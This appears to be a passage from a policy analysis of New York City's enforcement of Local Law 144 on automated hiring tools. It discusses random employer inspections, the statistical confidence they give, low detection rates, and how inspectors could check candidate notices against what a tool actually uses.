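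The agency has used inspections in other areas. In February 2026, DCWP (2026) announced that it was inspecting employment agencies across the city and had sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered businesses that week. The campaign concerned agencies that exploit job seekers, not software. But Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, and *Null Compliance* found no audits from any of them. An inspector already on the premises could ask whether the business uses a hiring tool.

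Other employers would be harder to inspect because the city has no register of those that use hiring tools. It could choose employers at random and ask each one what software it uses, how much weight it gives the output, and where it has published the audit. If inspectors checked 60 employers and found no breaches, the city could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of employers were in breach. If 5% were in breach, the chance of picking 60 compliant employers would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. The city cannot make a similar estimate from two recorded complaints in two years, because nobody knows how many breaches candidates would have noticed.

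That calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every breach they encounter. If all the potential violations at the 32 companies were real, the agency detected only about one in 17. At that detection rate, 60 clean inspections would be compatible with a breach rate of up to about 80%. The city would learn little from inspecting more employers unless it also improved the inspections.

A better inspection could check the employer's explanation as well as its paperwork. The yearly audit does not test whether the notice to candidates describes the tool correctly. An inspector who had the documentation and saw the tool demonstrated could compare its inputs with the qualifications and characteristics in the notice. If the tool scored candidates on gaps in employment but the notice listed only skills and experience, the inspector could find the omission without waiting for a rejected candidate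 to suspect it.
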